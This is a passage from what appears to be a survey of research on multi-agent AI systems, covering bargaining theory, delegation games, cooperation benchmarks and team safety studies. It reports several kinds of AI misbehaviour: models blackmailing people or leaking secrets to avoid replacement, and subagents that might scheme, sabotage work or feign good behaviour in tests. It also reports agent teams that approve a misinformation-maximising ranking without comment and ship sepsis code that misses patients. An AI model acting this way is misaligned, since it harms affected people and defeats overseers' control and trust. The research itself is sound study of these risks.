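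One simple bargaining game reaches this limit. A buyer and a seller each name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade halfway between the two. When values range from $0 to $100, the seller's best strategy, given the buyer's, is to ask for two thirds of their own value plus $25. The buyer offers two thirds of theirs plus $8.33. If a bicycle is worth $40 to its seller and $60 to the buyer, the seller asks for $51.67 and the buyer offers $48.33. Both have exaggerated by a sensible amount, but there is no sale, even though any price between $40 and $60 would have left both better off.

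The traders miss 7 of every 16 worthwhile sales, but these are the sales with the least to gain, so only about 16% of the total gain is lost. With a fixed price of 1/2, which each side can only accept or refuse, the expected gain is 1/8, or 75% of the single owner's. Each side then does best by accepting or refusing honestly, whatever the other side does. Kang and Vondrák show that if the buyer's and seller's values come from the same distribution, the best fixed price always secures at least half of the possible gain. They also show that the losses vanish as more buyers and sellers join the market, so the problem is worst for two parties who can deal only with each other.

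An outsider could remove the loss by paying the traders to take part. In the uniform case the subsidy would have to be at least 1/6, the whole expected gain from trade.

More skilful AI agents would not avoid the result, because it already assumes that both sides bargain as well as they can. Honest agents would not be enough either. If both agents truthfully disclosed their principals' limits and split the difference, a seller would have a reason to tell their own agent a higher limit than the real one. The loss would shrink if agents could prove what an object was worth to their principals, since the theorem assumes that nobody can check. The theorem also does not hold in some cases where the object has only a few possible values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, so a fixed price of 2 produces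 every worthwhile sale.

### Delegation games

In the sharing game and the bicycle sale, each agent wants exactly what its principal wants and never makes a mistake. Real agents may have different goals from their principals, and they may make mistakes. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) presents a model that allows for both. In a delegation game, each principal delegates to its own agent, and only the agents act. The model assigns one set of payoffs to the agents and another to the principals for the same actions, and the two sets may differ.

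In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 on the motorway, or 3 if the other car also takes it. It scores 2 on the beachfront road, or 0 if the other car also takes it. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. This is a failure of cooperation, because their average score would have been 4 if one had taken the beachfront road. It would be a failure of control if a car ignored its passenger's preference for the sea view.

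Sourbut and colleagues divide each kind of failure into alignment, which is about what the players want, and capability, which is about how well they pursue it. They measure each of the four resulting quantities on a scale from 0 to 1.

Individual alignment compares an agent's payoffs with its principal's. Adding a constant to someone's payoffs, or multiplying them all by 2, does not change what they prefer, so Sourbut and colleagues first put both sets of payoffs on a standard scale. If û is the principal's rescaled payoff function, u is the agent's and ‖û − u‖ is the distance between them, then

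IA = 1 − ½‖û − u‖

Individual alignment is 1 if an agent and its principal have the same preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. The agent that learned to value the sum of the payoffs now represents a company that cares only about its own. Its individual alignment is about 0.47 on the scale that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments.

Individual capability measures how close an agent comes to its best reply to what the others are doing. If the best reply would earn it 10 and the worst 0, an agent that earns 9 has a capability of 0.9.

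Collective alignment measures how far the agents want the same things. To calculate it, Sourbut and colleagues compare each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the group's total, and give more weight to agents with more at stake. In the sharing game, collective alignment is about 0.11 at λ = 0 and 1 at λ = 1. At λ = 1/3, where sharing becomes worthwhile, it is only about 0.29.

Collective capability measures how well the agents overcome whatever conflict remains. Let w* be the highest average payoff the agents could reach, w₀ the average in their worst Nash equilibrium, and w₁ the worst average once one allows for their individual mistakes. The agents have collective capability CC if they are sure of an average of at least

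w₁ + CC × (w* − w₀)

In the sharing game, two agents that make no mistakes have w* = 3 and w₀ = w₁ = 1. Their collective capability is 0 if both withhold and 1 if both share. The measure does not depend on how they manage to share, whether through penalties, promises or repetition.

Sourbut and colleagues' main theorem uses these measures to limit how much the principals can lose. The loss is the gap between the best average payoff the principals could have had and the average they get. With n principals, it is at most

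(4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w₁) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first part is the loss from agents wanting something different from their principals. m̂ᵢ is how much principal i has at stake, and K is a constant that depends on how distance is measured. The part in square brackets is the loss from the agents' mistakes and their failure to cooperate, and r converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale. R accounts for the agents, as a group, giving some principals more weight than those principals' stakes justify. It is zero if the agents weight all principals correctly or have identical preferences.

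For two perfectly controlled agents in the sharing game, the only part left is (1 − CC)(3 − 1). If both agents withhold, this equals 2, the principals' average loss.

Perfect control therefore does not guarantee a good outcome. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games every agent serves its principal flawlessly, yet the only equilibrium is almost as bad as the payoffs allow. Closer interests do not always help either. A modest concern for the other side solves the problem in the sharing game, but many games are harder. In some games with many possible actions, the agents' collective alignment can be arbitrarily close to 1 while the only equilibrium remains close to the worst possible outcome.

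Even perfect control and perfect cooperation together guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse. This doesn't determine how the gains are divided, so two agents might still agree on a deal that gives one principal nearly all of them. A single owner can ignore the division, but separate principals may argue mostly about it.

Sourbut and colleagues tested the measures on randomly generated games. They held three of the measures at 0.9, varied the fourth and generated 25 games at each step, most with about ten possible outcomes. The principals did better as any of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The general pattern also held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the theorem's limit on the loss became less precise. Since the theorem has a proof,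 the experiments mainly show how close the limit comes to the actual loss. Random payoffs may not reflect the situations real principals face, and the experiments did not use language models.

A second set of experiments tested whether an observer could estimate the measures from a sample of outcomes and payoffs. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. Judging capability requires comparing what agents achieved with what they could have achieved, but agents of fixed ability may never produce the better or worse outcomes needed for the comparison. An observer who only sees the agents acting together also can't tell how well each would do alone.

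The model leaves out principals who act for themselves and principals with more than one agent. It therefore doesn't cover a bicycle seller with a team of three agents, although a company could easily set up a similar team. Sourbut and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

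## Do findings from agent teams carry over to agents with conflicting interests?

In experiments on agent teams, researchers usually give all the agents one task and score the group on the result. These experiments can show that agents forget instructions, duplicate each other's work or miss each other's mistakes. In mixed-motive experiments, researchers score each agent separately and test whether the agents still reach an outcome that is good for all of them. Both kinds of experiment often use the same language models, so a developer with only one kind of result may be tempted to use it to predict the other.

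### What goes wrong in teams

Much of what researchers say about failing teams goes back to *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. A trace is a record of what the agents wrote and did in one attempt at a task. Expert annotators first studied 150 traces closely, and the researchers sorted the failures into 14 types. The annotators agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The researchers then checked a language model's labels against the experts' and used the model to label the full set.

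The 14 types form three groups: faults in the system's design, failures to check the result, and "inter-agent misalignment", which makes up about 32% of the failures. The six types in this last group are fairly ordinary failures, though the label seems to imply that the agents wanted different things. An agent restarts the conversation for no reason, fails to ask for information it lacks, drifts away from the task, withholds information, ignores what another agent has told it, or acts in a way that doesn't match its own reasoning. The mismatch between reasoning and action is the most common of the six, at about 13% of all failures, and it can occur with only one agent.

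Of the failure types, withholding information sounds most like a conflict of interest, but it accounts for only 0.85% of the failures. The agents in these traces had nothing to gain by withholding information, unlike the two companies' agents in the sharing game, so we can't infer from the low figure how often the same models would withhold it if they stood to gain.

Later papers interpret the label differently. *ToMAS* (2026) takes it to mean that agents fail to track or respond to each other's roles, knowledge or intentions, which fits most of the six types. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) includes "conflicting objectives" in its summary of the group, although none of the six types describes them. A reader of that summary could easily conclude that a third of team failures are conflicts of interest.

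Some failures in the group come from too much agreement. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of forecasting agents that criticised each other's views until pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority opinion. The paper classifies this as a communication breakdown under Cemri and colleagues' scheme.

### When does a team beat one agent?

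Other research tests whether a team does better than a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system simply joins their answers. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the problem as equals. A hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some direct discussion. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. They kept the prompts and tools the same and gave the single agent more rounds of work, so that it could use as much computation as a team.

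| Task | Worst team, compared with one agent | Best team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

The financial tasks suit a team because several agents can look into different sources at once, while a single agent must check them one at a time. In Minecraft, a single agent can make a diorite stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned looking up the recipe to one agent, checking supplies that every agent could already see to a second, and crafting to a third. The messages between them used up effort that a single agent would have spent on the task.

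Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern holds, teams will become less useful for any particular job as models improve. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, though it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they held back to test it. The results for software repair and command-line tasks are less certain, because each configuration attempted only 20 problems.

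Other work is less favourable to teams. *ToMAS* concludes from earlier studies that the simpler system generally does better when cost and computing power are equal. The financial tasks are a clear exception. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that software teams used the fewest tokens (the units of text a model processes) per agent with around eight agents, though total token use kept rising as the teams grew. This finding is about token use, so it doesn't show that a team of eight writes the best program.

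*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that one model can often replace a team of agents. If all the agents in a workflow run on the same model, a single copy can play each role in turn within one conversation and produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities. This often takes less computation, because the model can reuse text it has already processed.

These studies help someone decide how many agents to put on a job. A buyer and a seller don't make that decision together, because each will want their own agent even if one agent could handle the whole sale well. One model could still write both sides of the bicycle negotiation, but it would have to read only one side's notes at a time. That would shrink the saving, which depends on the agents sharing most of what they see.

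### CoopEval

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested what language models do when each has its own score. They told every model to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less. Both would do well by naming $5, but each can gain by undercutting the other, and this reasoning leads them down to $2.
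- In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If the first player invests and the second keeps everything, they get 0 and 20.
- In the Public Goods Game, each of three players can make a contribution that costs 1 and pays 0.5 to every player, including the contributor.

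The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Every possible combination of models played three times, and each model made more than 8,000 decisions.

Tewolde and colleagues scaled all the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. With no help, the models averaged 0.07. All except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step. The researchers had asked the models to get the most points, and defecting brings more points, so the defections were not due to a lack of skill.

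GPT-4o, the oldest of the models, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and averaged −0.13, which is worse than if everybody had defected. Its reasoning suggests that it often chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable", so its cooperation may have had little to do with goodwill. Either way, anyone it represented would have done worse than those whose agents cooperated less.

The researchers then added four mechanisms to encourage cooperation. Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and could see the last three rounds. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a probability of 50% would be enough to sustain cooperation if players responded to any defection by defecting forever. Under reputation, agents met a new partner each round and saw that partner's record. One version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners. Under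 mediation, an agent could let a mediator choose for it. The mediator's rules were public, such as cooperating if every agent had delegated and defecting otherwise. Under contracts, agents agreed on payments that depended on their actions. A contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma might make a defector pay the other player 2. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a version and the agents voted on which to use.

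| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well become more common. Without a mechanism, the one model that sometimes cooperates disappears. With repetition, mediation or contracts, models that use the mechanism badly disappear, and nearly all models end up cooperating.

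Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms, with some technical conditions for repetition and reputation. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't establish which outcome to expect. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the differences may be so large because contracts state the new incentives openly, whereas a reputation has to be interpreted. The models did respond oddly to reputations, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with newcomers that had no record. Tewolde warns that the ranking applies only to these versions of the mechanisms. Reputation might work better if the agents could first agree on how to judge a record.

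A good average across all agents can also hide a poor result for one of them. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. If one company had owned all the players, it would have had little reason to care how the points were divided.

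The first and last rows of the table are the most useful comparison for judging transfer. They cover the same models and underlying games, but the average rises from 0.07 to 0.80, so how much an agent cooperates depends heavily on its incentives. A team test measures cooperation under the most favourable incentives, because every agent's task is to help the group.

The researchers also included the Stag Hunt, a coordination game in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to coordinate on hunting the stag. A teamwork test might have predicted this weakness, but it could hardly have predicted that GPT-5.2 would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

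### Unfamiliar partners in the Concordia contest

CoopEval's games have a few clearly labelled options. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which agents instead played characters in a story and had to deal with each other through conversation. Concordia is software in which a language model acts as game master, narrating what happens when the characters try to do something. The contest's five types of scenario were merchants haggling over fruit, friends choosing a pub, workers deciding whether to strike, villages forming an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show.

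Twenty-five teams of people submitted agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the entries differed only in the code around it, for example in how an agent stored memories or planned its replies. In some scenarios, most participants were copies of the submitted agent. In others, the agent joined a group of characters with their own habits, such as stubbornness or cooperating only with those who cooperated. The organisers kept the final scenarios and characters secret until the evaluation.

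The average agent scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline, the "rational agent". Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills it seemed to require. The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The gap between the best agents and the baseline was largest in scenarios that required persuasion.

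Several participants said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios than in the final ones. Smith and colleagues suspect that these agents had become too specialised for the practice set. If skill at haggling with familiar characters doesn't reliably carry over to unfamiliar ones, a good record in a team is probably an even weaker guide to how well an agent will haggle with unfamiliar characters. But the model was small even by 2024 standards, sometimes produced meaningless text, and faced only 14 held-out scenarios, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

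### Agents that believe they are alike

Copies of one model often work together in a team, but they can also end up on opposite sides, as in the bicycle sale. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling agents that they are similar makes them cooperate when each still has its own score.

There is an argument for cooperating with a player that is likely to reason the same way. Suppose two players plan to defect in CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, which would give them 1 each. One of them believes that if it switches to cooperating, the other will switch too with probability b. Cooperating would give it 2 if the other switches and 0 otherwise, so it expects 2b, which is better than 1 if b is above 1/2. The argument is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. A player that considers only what it can cause will still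 defect, even against an exact copy of itself.

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% and recorded ten decisions at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of cases, but never at 100%. GPT-4o both cooperated and defected at every level.

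In their written reasoning, the six models mostly justified cooperating with similar agents as the best way to increase their own score, and they rarely mentioned the total. This suggests that they did not treat those agents as teammates, though their behavior can give that impression. Cooperation became much harder to achieve with three players.

The models were also bad at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. In a further test, the researchers told five models that the score came from a particular source, such as a personality test, a set of moral dilemmas or a series of random coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores based on random results much as they did to the others. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised the random scores as noise, but when such a score was 100%, DeepSeek V4 Pro still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma 4 about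 67%.

When the researchers used real measurements of similarity, scores based on agreement in moral reasoning or personality led to about 72% of the possible gain from cooperating. Scores based on a difficult knowledge test led to almost none of it, because the models' answers differed so much. Models that judged their own similarity to others from written explanations and decisions tended to rate it highly.

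Members of a team should cooperate whether or not they are alike, so a team has little reason to worry about how similar they are. Among rivals, a dishonest agent could claim to be similar to another and then defect. Kundu and colleagues warn about invented similarity scores, and about similar agents colluding against their users.

### Has anyone changed only whose payoff counts?

A direct test of transfer would keep the models, task, tools and messages the same and change only whose payoffs each agent should value. In the sharing game, it would compare λ = 1, where an agent values the other's payoff as much as its own, with λ = 0, where it values only its own. Experiments of this kind seem to be rare, though a few come close.

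In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents need information from each other to complete tasks worth $10,000 each. The researchers gave them a cooperative goal, but sending information brought the sender no reward. In one variation, the sender received a $1,000 bonus for every piece it shared. A model that starts sharing once there is a bonus must have been able to share before, while the problem is more likely to be competence if the bonus makes no difference. The researchers found that unwillingness had held some models back.

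Other variations kept the payoffs the same. One broke the general goal into steps: ask for what you need, send what others request and submit the task when you have everything. Another hid the other agents' earnings and the public error notices, which substantially improved the results of o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers suggest that comparing themselves with others had made these models defensive or competitive, even though the agents had a common task.

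However, the experiment did not involve real rivalry. Sharing cost the sender nothing even without the bonus, so the bonus gave an otherwise indifferent sender a reason to help. To create a conflict, the researchers could have charged the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) varies both the incentives and what a model knows about its partner. The model may learn that the partner is a copy of itself, or that the two share the same training but have had different conversations. In one set of choices, the model can keep more of the tasks it prefers, or accept b units of a less preferred task so that the partner gets c more units of a task the partner prefers. If a unit matters equally to both, a model that accepts values the partner's payoff at least b/c times as much as its own. This nearly measures λ. But the design loosely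 imitates agents that no human directs, so it tests the models' own preferences, whereas a company's bargaining agent should follow the company's.

*Shapley-Coop* (2025) tested one method in both social dilemmas and software development. Self-interested agents negotiated prices for their help and credit for their contributions, which improved cooperation in both settings. This suggests a method for resolving conflicts can also be useful in work normally given to teams, but it doesn't show whether an agent that did well in one setting would do well in the other.

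### What can a team test show about rivals?

There are few direct tests, so we have to ask which skills depend on the other agent's motives. Clear message formats probably carry over well. If one agent thinks a price includes delivery and the other doesn't, they will have trouble whether they belong to one company or two. Rules about what a message must contain carry over less well, because a buyer shouldn't tell the seller the highest price it would pay.

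Findings about division of labour also carry over in part. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that several agents could help a company research a supplier, because the agents can search different sources at once. The company could then send one agent to negotiate. Two companies could split up the research in the same way, but they would also have to agree on who pays and find a way to check that each had shared what it found.

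Keeping track of other agents is useful on either side of a negotiation. *ToMAS* reports that agents often fail to combine information spread among them even when their messages get through. An agent with this weakness would probably also forget which offers a supplier had made. But an agent that remembers what another agent said may still not know whether it is true. In a team, an agent can usually treat a false statement as an honest mistake.

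This also limits what we can learn from tests of checking. Kim and colleagues estimated that centralised teams, where an orchestrator checks the work, wasted much less effort on errors that spread than independent teams did. Suppose such a checker catches 95 of every 100 honest mistakes. A dishonest supplier who could try different lies might soon learn to use only the kinds that the checker misses. The 95% success rate would then be almost useless for predicting how many of the supplier's lies the checker would catch.

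Bargaining and keeping promises are even harder to test in a team. Two teammates may discuss who does which task, but neither has to hold out for a better share of the result. A teammate that says it will finish a file by noon has nothing to gain by breaking that promise. If it misses the deadline, it may have forgotten or misjudged the work. Even if it finishes on time, we don't know what it would do if it could gain by breaking the promise.

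Failures in team tests are therefore better evidence of how agents will perform against rivals than successes are. An agent that can't follow a conversation when everyone is trying to help it is unlikely to manage when someone is trying to mislead it. There are exceptions. The forecasting agents that gave in to the majority, for example, might have defended their views for longer if their interests had been opposed, though not necessarily for good reasons.

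### Do good players make good teammates?

There is some evidence that behaviour in games predicts teamwork. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), 41 open-weight models played games from behavioural economics, then worked in teams on four kinds of scientific task. A model's behaviour in the games helped predict how complete, accurate and well made its team's work would be. Models that coordinated on high effort wrote more accurate reports, and models that tended to withdraw from joint activities did worse on all three measures. Size and general ability explained only part of the differences in how the models played.

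Training on games may also help. Hao and colleagues describe MARSHAL, a 2025 method that trains a model by having it play both cooperative and competitive games against itself. The model got better at strategy and improved on multi-agent benchmarks. Because the training included cooperative games, the gains can't be attributed to experience of conflict alone.

The recent models in CoopEval defected in social dilemmas because they followed an instruction to maximise their own points. If the researchers had told them to maximise the group's points, following instructions would have meant cooperating. GPT-4o cooperated most when there was no mechanism to support cooperation, but that would be a strange reason to choose it for a team, since it sometimes worked out the best move and then picked at random anyway.

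More capable models may even cooperate less in the games but perform better in teams. Tewolde cites two studies from 2025 in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, average performance rose with the models' general ability in every kind of team. A developer who chose a model for its willingness to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma could therefore end up with a weaker team. The ability to settle on high effort together seems a better criterion, because teams need it too.

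Even then, improving how a model plays the games may not improve the quality of its work. In the study of 41 models, when the models were prompted to think about what the other agents knew and wanted, they became more cooperative in the games. Their teams also completed more of the scientific tasks, but the quality and accuracy of the work stayed about the same.

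## Can agents run by one developer still work at cross purposes?

A developer who owns every agent in a team and gives them all the same goal still can't be sure that they will pursue it. This is a serious objection to classifying systems by their principals. If a coding agent pursues a goal other than good code, it may hide faults from its supervisor, much as a seller's agent hides the seller's lowest price from a buyer. A team of such agents would need some of the precautions that people take with rivals.

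### Supervisors and subagents

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar argue that a model that supervises other models faces what economists call a principal-agent problem. Somebody delegates work to an agent that knows more about the work and may want something different. Agency loss is the gap between the result the principal wanted and the one it gets. (The principal here is the supervising model, in the looser sense of the word.)

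They illustrate the problem with a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard a worker digs. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the worker gains nothing by working hard, so the owner can expect only $1,000. If the owner instead pays $100 for each good find, the worker does better by working hard, and the owner can expect about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

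Economists call it moral hazard when a principal can't observe what an agent does, as when an owner can't watch a worker. In adverse selection, the principal doesn't know what the agent is like before dealing with it, as when someone buys a used car from a seller who knows the car's faults. Rauba and colleagues apply both ideas to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its principal doesn't share. Moral hazard covers a model that secretly sabotages its work, and adverse selection covers one that behaves well in tests to win trust that it will later abuse.

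Part of the argument is that each subagent reads documents and gets results that its supervisor never sees. Nobody can reliably read a model's aims from its internal parameters, and the explanation a subagent sends back may leave out the reasoning that led to its answer. The supervisor could ask for all the material, but a model can take in only so much text at once, and rereading everything would leave little reason to delegate the job.

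The evidence is thinner for the other part, that subagents may have goals nobody gave them. Rauba and colleagues rely mainly on experiments in which models deceived or harmed people. In simulations by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, for example, models sometimes blackmailed people or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. These experiments show that models can act against the people they work for. But the researchers deliberately created a threat to the model or a conflict of goals, and a subagent writing one module of a program normally faces neither.

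Rauba and colleagues call their discussion of models that scheme against other models "forward-looking" and report no experiment of their own. They also argue that it is natural to treat models as maximisers, since developers train them to optimise objectives. But a model that has learned to score well in training doesn't necessarily maximise anything after deployment, as GPT-4o's random choices in CoopEval suggest.

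Incentives also require some knowledge of what an agent wants. The mine owner knows that the worker wants money, but a developer has nothing obvious to offer a coding agent. Rauba and colleagues' other suggestions, such as audits and better screening, require less of this knowledge.

Unequal information can put agents at cross purposes even when they report truthfully and their incentives fully agree. For example, two honest rescuers with a shared goal could end up at different doors if each knows something the other doesn't.

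### Less careful in a team than alone

A model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to both single agents and teams running on the same model. In every task, better business results tended to come with worse results by some ethical standard.

Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs in which agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed each other to produce a proposal for a client. The researchers based the jobs on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. This job was based on Countrywide Financial, which had raised its profits through discriminatory lending, leading to a $355 million settlement. A language model graded each proposal for its business value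 and for how well it followed Claude's constitution.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored higher for business value and about 2.9 points lower for ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still about 2.3 points. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

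The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, usually didn't consider ethics. Agents with broader roles sometimes objected, but the other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one of the two software tasks, an agent proposed a news ranking that would recommend as much misinformation as possible. The agent that had to approve the plan had built a more balanced ranking itself, but approved the plan without mentioning the difference.

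Shen and colleagues found that working in a team can make a model less ethical, but doesn't always do so. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents almost disappeared in the consulting jobs and in a task about treating patients, but it stayed the same in the news task. Two of OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5 mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

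### Eight coders and a sepsis classifier

Four of the same researchers then looked for the cause and for remedies in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). The study used five Claude models, up to the highly capable Mythos Preview. The models' main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and every missed case was fatal.

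The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but no program could do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the cases. The agents had information about both targets and had to choose which one to give up.

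In the basic team, a project manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. The coders couldn't message each other, but every agent on the team could run the code in a shared workspace. For comparison, the researchers gave the whole program to a single agent. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each model and measured safety as the percentage of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

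With Mythos Preview, the team scored about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five models, so the earlier study's result, in which the gap nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5, doesn't show that better models will solve the problem. However, the two studies organised their teams differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

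### What made the teams safer?

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many changes to the basic team. They had coders review each other's work, appointed separate reviewers, and had the manager do the reviewing. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. A group chat helped with some models.

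Two other changes worked better, especially together. One was a safety lead, a coder with responsibility for the safety of the whole program and permission to change any file. The other was a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows how many percentage points higher each arrangement scored than the basic team:

| Model | Single agent | Document only | Safety lead only | Both |
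|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59 | +54 | +79 | +84 |
| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +16 | +23 | +29 |
| Opus 4.6 | +35 | +7 | +38 | +36 |
| Opus 4.1 | +5 | +11 | −1 | +11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | +5 | +16 | +19 |

Only the combination reliably brought teams into the range of single agents. Those single agents included one that was reminded it was responsible for safety, so the comparison wasn't just between a team that had been told about safety and an agent that hadn't. The combination also improved the teams' worst runs.

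Higher safety scores used more of the budget, because catching more cases meant treating more people. The task didn't rank these two targets, so a team that protected the budget hadn't disobeyed an explicit order. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as their standard because they thought it showed what an aligned and fully informed decision-maker would do. This seems reasonable when a missed case is fatal, but the gap measures how far a team departed from that choice, not from a clear instruction.

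Another version of the experiment used a news recommender. The agents had to choose 50 articles from a set of 90, half of them misinformation. The chosen articles had to attract at least 5 million views in total, and at most 5% of them could be misinformation. Neither target could be met. Even the 50 most popular articles had only about 4.3 million views, and 72% of them were misinformation. Only 45 articles were accurate, so any selection of 50 had to include at least five misinformation articles, or 10%.

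On this task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17 points. A developer who tested only the recommender might therefore have trusted a Mythos Preview team with the sepsis task, where its gap was far larger than the other teams' gaps. The safety lead and document together brought most teams close to the single agent again, though the Opus 4.6 team stayed about 8 points below it.

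The researchers also returned to the ten consulting jobs. Teams running on Opus 4.1 again wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent. Opus 4.7 showed some sign of a gap, and the other models' gaps were smaller. Adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team was enough to make the Opus 4.1 teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's, and adding a safety document improved them further.

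### Somebody else's job

Srinivasan and colleagues' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists have used since the 1960s for people's tendency to do less in an emergency when others could also act. In the sepsis task, this could lead a coder not to run the finished program on real patient records, and so never see how many cases it missed. It could also lead a coder who saw the missed cases to leave them alone because the fault was in somebody else's module.

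To test this, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix that harm. It also recorded whether agents passed the problem to a colleague or argued that it didn't need fixing. With Mythos Preview, teams tested less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed.

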